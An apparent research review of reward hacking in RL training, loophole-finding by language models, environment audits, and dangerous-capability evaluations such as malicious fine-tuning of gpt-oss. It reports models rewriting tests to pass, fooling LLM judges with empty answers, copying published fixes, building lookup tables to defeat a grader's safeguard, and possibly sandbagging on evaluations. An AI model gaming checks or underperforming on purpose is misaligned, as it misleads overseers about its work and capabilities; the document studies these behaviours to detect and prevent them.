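In one historical system, an airline passenger earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. RL found a plan that included "hidden city" tickets, where the passenger books a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and skips the last leg. Under the plan, the passenger would take only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop, and would not link a frequent-flyer account. The judge matched this one plan to nine of the ten loopholes that airlines later closed.

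Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans per system. Best-of-n samples all 60 from the untrained model without adding prohibitions. Iterated prompting adds prohibitions as RL does but never changes the weights. Evolutionary search repeatedly has a language model combine two existing plans and alter the result, and keeps the plans that score highest. The table gives recall, and its last column is an average over all 72 systems, calculated from the other figures.

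| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional | All 72 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 53.0% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 46.1% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 54.8% |
| RL | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 56.1% |

RL did best on the historical systems, and 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 84% for best-of-n. The airline system has ten known loopholes, and the percentages imply that the other historical systems do too. If so, RL found 196 of 320 and best-of-n found 172. A single plan can match nine loopholes, so much of this difference could come from a few systems. On the fictional systems, RL found fewer loopholes than best-of-n or evolutionary search. It was also slightly behind evolutionary search on the synthetic systems, so its lead across all 72 systems is about one point.

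The evolved plans are probably less useful than their recall suggests. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language model rated their feasibility on the historical systems at 1.9, compared with 2.8 for both the RL plans and the iterated prompting plans. Liu and colleagues think many of the evolved plans relied on invented details about the institutions.

### Why RL led only on real regulations

Liu and colleagues point out that each synthetic or fictional system was built around a planted weakness, so the methods have less to find once they have found it. This could explain small gaps between methods, but not why best-of-n beat RL by 8.5 points on the fictional systems. Part of the reason may be the growing list of prohibitions, which requires RL and iterated prompting to avoid the planted weakness after their first success. Best-of-n can keep exploiting it in different ways, so it may match more of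 the known loopholes related to it. Iterated prompting also did about 10 points worse than best-of-n on the fictional systems and 11 points worse on the historical ones.

Iterated prompting and RL both add prohibitions, so comparing them gives the best estimate of what changing the weights contributed. RL's advantage was 18.4 points on the historical systems, 5.5 on the synthetic ones and 1.2 on the fictional ones. The model had probably read about many of the real loopholes during pretraining, and it could already produce more than half of them with best-of-n sampling. RL may therefore have done more to help the model use what it knew about real institutions than to teach it to find new weaknesses in unfamiliar rules.

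Much of RL's lead on the historical systems was already there with the first successful strategy, which alone matched 44.4% of the known loopholes with RL, 33.8% with best-of-n and 31.9% with iterated prompting. Later strategies added 16.9 points for RL and 20 for best-of-n. If the first success usually came in the first iteration or two, training on the same system can't explain much of this early lead. The lead may have been chance, or the model may have carried over what it had learned from other systems. If the model did carry over learning, the budgets were not really equal, because RL benefited from plans for other systems while the other methods started afresh on each one.

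Another experiment suggests that such carry-over can be large. Liu and colleagues trained the model on the historical systems and then tested it on the synthetic and fictional ones. Its best checkpoint had recall more than 15 points higher on both than a model trained directly on those systems, and higher than every method in the table. RL may teach a general skill at finding loopholes, and a prompt search confined to one environment would not show what a model might do after training on many. A prompt could also carry lessons from one system to another, but none of the comparison methods did this.

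The choice of model also matters. Four other open-weight models that Liu and colleagues trained in the same way had recall between 46% and 52% on the historical systems, lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B achieved with best-of-n and no training. All these figures come from a very small budget, so they are weak evidence of what a long training run would find.

The results depend on language-model judges, which seem fairly reliable here. The judge that matched strategies to loopholes agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. To check whether RL was exploiting the scoring model instead of the regulations, Liu and colleagues asked the planning model which of two plans would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is weak evidence that RL wasn't exploiting the scoring model because, as Wahi notes, an optimizer can exploit a flaw in an evaluator without understanding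 it. The matches with real amendments are better evidence that many of the strategies exploit the regulations.

Liu and colleagues also tried telling the model to hack the system and find a loophole, but it often refused. It almost never refused when they asked it to maximize the score, even though its plans exploited loopholes. An evaluator without a helpful-only model may therefore learn more by asking the model to maximize the reward than by asking it what is wrong with the reward.

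### The 25-fold gap

In the opening chart of Liu and colleagues' paper, RL's best score is 25 times that of iterated prompting. The chart covers one rule system, about social media engagement. Iterated prompting reached 720 points there, so RL must have reached about 18,000. Wahi warns against treating this ratio as a general measure of how much more RL exploits rewards.

The scoring rule gives one point for every 1,000 views, with no apparent upper limit, so a plan can score 25 times as much as another that uses the same loophole if the simulator predicts more views for it. Other rule systems have very different scales. In a set of longer RL runs, the best score was 328 for credit cards and 72,000 for government procurement. The chart also compares RL with the method that had the lowest recall on the historical systems. Across all 32 of those systems, RL's recall was only 1.4 times that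 of iterated prompting.

### How reflective prompt search differs

None of the three comparison methods searches for a better prompt the way GEPA does. Best-of-n keeps the prompt fixed. Iterated prompting changes it, but only by adding prohibitions, which don't tell the model what works. The third method, an evolutionary search, evolves plans instead of prompts, although Liu and colleagues call it EvoPrompt after an earlier method that evolved prompts. None of the three examines why a plan failed, so they don't test the kind of reflection that Agrawal and colleagues credit for GEPA's efficiency.

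A budget of 60 plans would hardly test GEPA either. GEPA uses at least six rollouts for each revision, so 60 plans would allow at most ten revisions. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, it needed hundreds of rollouts to match RL.

A fair comparison would also have to control what the prompt writer can see. The simulator outputs a step-by-step explanation of its calculations, which would be ideal feedback for GEPA but can reveal the hidden rules that turn actions into points. Liu and colleagues kept those rules from the RL-trained model so that it could not search them directly for weaknesses. If GEPA found more loopholes than RL training did, the extra information might be the reason. Running GEPA once with the explanations and once with only the scores would show how much the explanations helped.

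## Checking training environments for exploits before a run

Before a training run, a developer needs to know whether the environment contains exploits and whether the run is likely to find them. A run can miss exploits that exist. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of planted exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*, and the researchers found it harder than expected to get models to hack them through RL. RL can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries, just as it couldn't reinforce right answers in the locked models that never produced one. Attacking an environment can show that an exploit exists, but whether training finds it also depends on the model, the problems and the training settings.

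### Predicting which loophole training finds first

When a program can't check an answer, developers often use a language model as the judge. It compares the answer with a reference solution and gives a reward if they match. Some judges accept answers with no content, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which of these patterns a model will exploit first. Their predictor is exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step:

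exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the model's responses that consist of the pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. In one run, 2.13% of the starting model's responses only claimed authority for the answer, such as "my advanced algorithms", and the judge accepted such a claim on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted vague citations of theorems on 90% of problems, but these made up only 0.59% of responses, so their exposure was about 1.4. The model exploited the claim of authority first.

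Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using seven judges, and tracked 14 patterns. At regular checks, they measured how often the model gave a wrong answer that used a pattern and fooled the judge. They counted a pattern as having taken off when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row. At least one pattern took off in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to do so had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2.

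Exposure has a smaller advantage over false-positive rate alone at predicting whether a pattern takes off at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, ranking by exposure placed patterns that took off above patterns that didn't 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for false-positive rate alone. A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge graded the model's ordinary answers more accurately than another (97.9% versus 93.3%) but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

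### How rare an exploit has to be

Left alone, the model almost never produced the patterns. Among 174,760 sampled responses, only 19 matched any of the 14. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the total exposure would be

256 × 19 / 174,760 ≈ 0.028 rewarded responses per step

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off, and an exposure of 0.028 is about 70 times lower. The patterns that took off earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they did. At 0.028 rewards per step, earning 234 would take about 8,400 steps, but the runs lasted 300.

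Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities artificially. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data, and they rotated these shares to test the same judge with models that had different habits. The results are good evidence that propensity matters, but they don't show how often an ordinary model would hack such a judge. In three runs without the added examples, no pattern took off. In six further runs with only two patterns added, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure again identified the first one to take off every time.

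The 1.92 figure is not a general safety threshold. In an experiment from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When the word was "Tuesday", it appeared in 0.16% of stories before training, or about 0.2 per batch of 128, and in 47.7% after 100 steps. The learning rate was 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used, which probably explains part of the difference. Batch size also matters. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a run with 25,088 responses per step, like the MiMo-V2.6 run described below, would produce an average of 2.7 such responses per step, although each would count for less in a batch that large.

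### Why hard problems encourage hacking

All the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues saw happened on hard problems, which the starting model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easier ones, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take off. GRPO's advantages can explain much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a problem, each accepted response has an advantage of

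√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

(The 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much effect on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can encourage hacking as well. In one series of runs, the hidden word appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, 47 steps when it was trivial, and 77 steps when the model could improve at it gradually. The two results are compatible because the rewards differ. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task reward, so when every response did the task perfectly, only the hidden word could make one response score higher than another. With Lyu and colleagues' judges, an exploit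 could earn no more than a correct answer, so it had little advantage on problems the model could already solve.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting model, so it predicts only the first pattern to take off. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the other pattern took off 10, 20 or 130 steps later and eventually replaced the first. Its exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, well below 1.92. Once one exploit makes up most responses, the average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. Another pattern can then become more common only if the judge accepts it more often, and the patterns that took over all had higher false-positive rates than the ones they replaced.

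Blocking one loophole may therefore gain little time. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited first. Another pattern took off instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other. In three of four such runs with one pattern blocked, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take off first. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of ordinary responses, so producing the pattern gave the model almost no advantage.

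### Exploits too rare to sample

Sampling can measure a propensity only if the exploit turns up in the sample. In another project, EleutherAI tried to estimate lower rates by writing the beginning of a model's reasoning for it. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on coding solutions that used exploits and included no reasoning, then let the copy reason before answering. They gave the first words of that reasoning to the original model and checked whether it went on to use the exploit. To correct for the artificial start, they weighted each result by how likely the original model was to write those words compared with the copy. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely to write them, an exploit counted as a thousandth of one.

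At the first checkpoint, this method estimated that the model exploited 3 problems in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The borrowed reasoning usually expressed an intention to cheat, but most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to lead to exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". A prompt that tells a model to look for hacks could also miss these exploits, because the model finds them by accident while trying to do the task.

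The change in the estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted which exploits would become common. However, the test mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, and EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning in place of RL.

### Cheating in the fine-tuning data

A model can develop a tendency to hack before RL begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passed. Only two of the eight models trained directly with RL learned to cheat.

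They then collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which a filter based on the same test can't detect. After fine-tuning on this data, models still cheated in almost none of their attempts, but RL brought the cheating back. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not cheated when trained with RL alone, but when it was fine-tuned first, it cheated in 96% of attempts by the end of RL. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate test with three small models and a fixed total of 2,000 examples, cheating started later when 5% of the examples involved cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

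The fine-tuning data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through RL alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Developers should therefore repeat the exploit check whenever they change the starting checkpoint, even if the environment stays the same.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

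*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of hacking, defined as the first step in which at least half of the rollouts hack. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and adjusts the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch. It learns the size of these adjustments from a few real RL runs.

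The main test used 992 programming problems. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but did not include its code, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predictions based on five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, because the onset varied so much between runs. For one set-up, both errors were zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

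Across different models and set-ups, the initial hacking rate alone did not predict the onset of hacking well. This is compatible with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who used exposure to rank patterns within a single run. Deng and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first and when there were more attempts per problem. Four orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the onset in real runs by an average of 96.6% compared with four more standard ones.

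The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves compute once it replaces three large runs. But it needs reference runs in which the hacking occurs and a way to detect it, so it can't discover an exploit.

### Attacking the tests with a language model

A developer can ask a strong model to attack the environment to look for unknown exploits. Rajan (2026) did this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The model had to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a patch as an exploit only if it passed the tests and then behaved differently from the official fix on further inputs. One exploit applied the old behaviour only when it detected that particular test functions were calling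 it.

Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average over three runs, and for 35 tasks in at least one run. Whether a task appears free of exploits therefore depends on how capable the model searching for them is.

These rates probably overstate the danger in training. A patch that differs from the official fix can still be valid. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks had an exploit that behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. The attacker also saw the first 30 lines of the official fix, which a model in training would not. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of the patches that passed were the official fix. The June version of the study reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it included three tasks where the only passing patches were correct.

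Rajan also checked training data that other developers had selected using tests. A language model reviewed 873 patches from the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B and classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. Many were probably unintentional mistakes, but one patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. The results of Khalifa and colleagues suggest that even a few such examples could make later RL riskier.

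Repairing the tests can introduce new errors. When a language model wrote additional tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the official fix. In one version of the process, a second model judged that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A test that rejects correct answers makes honest success rarer, which could make any remaining exploit more rewarding. Prime Intellect saw a similar effect when it banned the letter "v" in a task with a hidden bonus for "silver". The ban made the task harder, and the model hacked more.

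*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a larger audit, in which three frontier models looked for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the grading code. The models found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%). Some tasks had several different exploits, so developers have to search again after each repair.

### Screening before the MiMo-V2.6 run

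Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, ran this kind of repeated search before training the two models described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In earlier experiments, its models had often passed coding tests by finding the published fix, for example by installing a newer version of the software and copying from it. The engineers removed leftover build files and later versions of the software from the environments and restricted network access. A "hack agent", guided by examples of past cheating, then searched for remaining exploits and found many that had not appeared in earlier training. The engineers kept fixing exploits and rerunning the agent until it found none in any environment.

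Some hacking still occurred in the final run. Xiaomi audited attempts throughout, and a grader that compared attempts at the same coding task gave confirmed hacks zero reward. A hack that the grader always catches has an exposure of zero, however often the model tries it. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. Each training step used 25,088 attempts, so if the percentage refers to all of them, a step could have included up to about 500 confirmed hacks, plus any that the grader missed. Xiaomi doesn't break these attempts down, so it is unclear whether the run found new kinds of exploit or repeated known ones in places the agent had overlooked. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) also combines preparation of the environments with checks during execution and audits of finished attempts.

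### What the Avalon-M1 run exposed

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give a much more detailed account of exploits found during training in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They had audited the environments before launch, but during the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for suspicious commands and large clusters of identical scores. They also reconstructed the three highest-scoring solutions in each environment to see what each one did.

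Many of the fixes dealt with crashes, grading errors and other faults unrelated to hacking. The table lists the reward hacks and how many repositories needed a fix for each. Some repositories needed several fixes.

| Weakness | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback revealed the answer | Failed submissions returned the names of the hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer scored well | Printing "error" for every WebAssembly program earned 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
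| Agents passed the work to existing software | A server supposedly written in Rust launched one written in Python | 15 |
| Agents could retrieve the solution | The project's version history included the later fix | 14 |
| The reward had a design flaw | Playing passively earned as much as playing actively | 11 |
| Agents stored answers in a table | A C compiler looked up outputs instead of compiling | 2 |

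The C compiler got past a safeguard against this kind of cheating. The grader changed the variable names and spacing in its test programs so that stored outputs would no longer match. One agent ran an existing compiler on the training programs and stored the results in a table whose index ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest solution scored 289.

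When the engineers closed one exploit, agents often found another. After the engineers removed later fixes from the version history in one environment, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded code or changes from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Zarov and colleagues also used coding tasks from MiMo, apparently the set that Xiaomi released publicly. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks (19%), the finished implementation was still in the repository on another branch. Xiaomi's hack agent may not have missed this flaw, because the released tasks may differ from the ones it screened. Screening that finds no exploits covers only the exact version of the environment that the agent attacked.

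Many of these weaknesses were first found in the model's attempts, not in code review, so Zarov and colleagues call the model being trained "the most thorough auditor". This is good evidence against relying on code review, but weaker evidence that a dedicated search would have failed. Zarov and colleagues now recommend tests that submit empty and constant answers to every grader. A short script that did this could have caught some of the problems, though the lookup table would have been harder to anticipate.

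Their account also doesn't separate exploits the starting model would have produced from those that appeared only after training changed it. Each audit ran up to 100,000 sessions, so the number of attempts alone might explain many of the exploits found. One could test this by running the starting model for the same number of sessions without updating its weights, then checking which exploits appeared only in the training run.

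## Measurements on dangerous capabilities

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads open weights can train them further, so testing only the released version would have missed much of what someone determined to misuse the model could do. The fine-tuning substantially raised scores on many biology tests, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could use a web browser. It made little difference in cybersecurity.

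### The simulated attacker

The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, specialist training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. Such an attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. OpenAI played this role with the RL software it uses for its reasoning models, and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. It also made a helpful-only version, which refused almost nothing and kept the original model's scores on general benchmarks.

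The researchers mainly compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the trained gpt-oss scored no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that the trained model was below the threshold too. The researchers used a helpful-only o3 for biology and the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for cybersecurity.

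This argument depends on the earlier judgement about o3, and o3 may not have been far below the threshold. By the time of the study, OpenAI was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. However, training on biology questions may raise test scores more than practical ability, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

### Biology

The researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned about biology questions. The training data came from public and internal question sets and from the browsing tasks used to train OpenAI's Deep Research. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers also had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

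On one test of long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to respond, while the trained version did better than the human experts. The trained version did worse than the experts at debugging protocols, despite the extra practice. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other in-house tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained version did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser.

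Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so the total gain is a poor measure of how much training adds to a good prompt. Suppose the released model scores 0, a helpful-only version with a browser scores 70, and training that version on biology raises its score to 75. If a prompt search raised the helpful-only version's score to 73 instead, it would recover 0.97 of the gap between the released model and the trained one, but only 0.6 of the gap between the helpful-only version and the trained one. The second figure is the useful one for an evaluator who already has a helpful-only model.

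The browser's contribution is harder to classify because an evaluator can provide a browser without changing the weights, but the researchers also trained gpt-oss to use it better. Without that training, the model might have searched badly and gained less from the browser.

The researchers had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer, but this extra computing at test time did not raise accuracy on either of the two tests they tried. This suggests the model's mistakes were mostly consistent, since voting would have corrected many random ones.

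A model may also fail because it never learned the relevant facts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse, they did about equally well. This is some evidence that an attacker could not gain much by restoring the biology data, but the models may differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues still list further pretraining, for example on the filtered documents, as something that might have made the model more capable.

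### Cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity version, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The model had a web browser and a command line with standard security software. They kept professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks that require a longer series of steps.

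Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints. The researchers then tried several other ways to get more from gpt-oss:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals | No benefit, because the model never refused these tasks |
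| Web browser | The model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time |
| RL on 264 challenges | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes | No improvement |
| Sampling several possible next steps and letting the model pick one | A minor gain, at most four points |
| Repeating the whole task | An estimated 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges |

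The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning came from a precursor of o3, and the researchers also tried having gpt-oss rewrite them in its own words, in case the unfamiliar style was the obstacle. With password-locked models, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but here a whole set of them brought no improvement. This is what one would expect if the ability were missing and not merely hidden. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can fail when RL would succeed, but in this case RL also gained little.

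However, the model's mistakes suggest that a better prompt or scaffold might have helped. Most were general agent failings, such as misunderstanding the time limits on its tools, waiting for slow commands, giving up on promising approaches and guessing. Wallace and colleagues reason that a little more training on hacking could not be expected to fix these failings, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent. But a sentence in the prompt could explain the time limits, and a simple program could stop commands that run too long. Under METR's guidance on sorting failures, some of these would probably count as fixable defects, and a search like GEPA is well suited to finding them.

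Wallace and colleagues do not report using automated prompt search. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, and that earlier research got better results with scaffolds that track progress and delegate subtasks. A prompt search might therefore have improved performance on these tasks more than RL did.

By METR's standard, needing a hint for one particular task is a real limitation. The zero scores on the simulated networks are therefore better evidence of missing skills, although a larger budget might have raised them, as it did on AISI's simulated network.

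The estimate of 367 attempts is rough because it comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to their scores. Whether an attacker could make that many attempts depends on the consequences of failing. Someone looking for flaws in published source code can fail in private as often as they like. On a live system, if each attempt had a 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker would have only about a 2.5% chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed.

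Tools can also make a model look more capable than it is. Solutions to many capture-the-flag challenges are online, so OpenAI blocked the sites that contained them, as well as pages with a challenge's answer or distinctive name, and saw no cheating afterwards. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. An improved check found 11 more cases in which a team of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 of them right, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

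### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain even after robust fine-tuning, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not train those other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This somewhat strengthens the case for release, because gpt-oss would have added less to what was already available. But they point out that a series of releases could each add little and together make the best open models dangerous, so developers also need to look at absolute risk.

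The study is weaker evidence about the upper limit of what gpt-oss can do. The training sets were small, and the cybersecurity set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so an attacker with better data might have done better. I think the results are fairly good evidence that nobody could cheaply turn this model into something much more dangerous than o3. They are of little use for judging newer models, which may have more latent ability that training could bring out.

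### Prompting and training on the same hacking tasks

Two of the experiments on password-locked models allow a direct comparison on hacking tasks. In the test by Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, one example in the prompt recovered 21% of the gain from brief training, and ten turns of prompting by another model recovered 63%. In the study by Taylor, Black and colleagues, prompts recovered only about 20%.

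The first study used prompts from another model that could react to the answers, while the second used fixed prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Prompts might work much better or much worse at overcoming an ordinary model's weaknesses in hacking than they did at overcoming these deliberate locks.

### Helpful-only tests of closed models

Most people who might misuse a closed model can't train its weights, so removing refusals matters more than training the model on dangerous tasks. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, while a helpful-only version attempted the task but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require.

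Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant of the model was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1 at the same kind of task. Comparing a helpful-only model with the released one measures the effect of refusals. Anthropic would have to train a model on influence campaigns to find out what that training would add.

Safeguards outside the model can also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations can apply to use Mythos for legitimate work in those fields. An outside evaluator with access only to Fable could easily underestimate what an approved Mythos user, or someone who got around Fable's safeguards,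 could do.

A helpful-only model might still underperform on purpose. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then searched the transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpful answers, and signs that the model had considered any of these.

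The check works best if a model that underperforms on purpose at least sometimes reveals this in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz doubts that developers can rely on this assumption in future, and expects it to fail just when it matters most. The password-locked models support his doubt, since researchers trained them to give bad answers without needing to reason about it. But unlike Opus 4.6, those models were built to underperform.

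Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may have stronger "covert capabilities" than Anthropic believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Either would make low scores less reassuring.

### Experts working with the model

Anthropic also tests what experts can achieve with a model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on the exercise for Mythos 5.2, in which participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5.

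But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it cited loosely relevant papers and mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic had seen similar weaknesses in earlier models. It had judged that several weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and it found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on them. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only CB-1, which covers existing weapons.

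An exercise of this kind is also a prompt search, carried out by people who understand the subject. They can notice a bad answer, rephrase the question and supply facts that the model lacks. This makes the test more realistic than a fixed set of questions but less controlled, because the final report partly reflects the experts' own ability. The experts were also not necessarily good at prompting. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic links to the products and tools they used and not necessarily to the model, so better tools might have produced better reports.

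Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably has not reached CB-2, but expects someone will eventually find a way to overcome the weaknesses of such models, and doubts that this method would reveal it in advance. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to state what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that score, it is hard to tell how much undiscovered ability would change the decision.

### Acceleration of AI research

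Developers also worry about models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic can look for evidence of this in its own work, where engineers use the models on real projects with whatever prompts and tools they find most useful. In September 2026, it reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Studying real use avoids some of the difficulty of designing a good test, but it takes time, and it measures how staff use a model now, even though a better workflow might be possible.

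According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The 1.9 figure is close enough to a doubling that a modest underestimate would matter. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for this risk.

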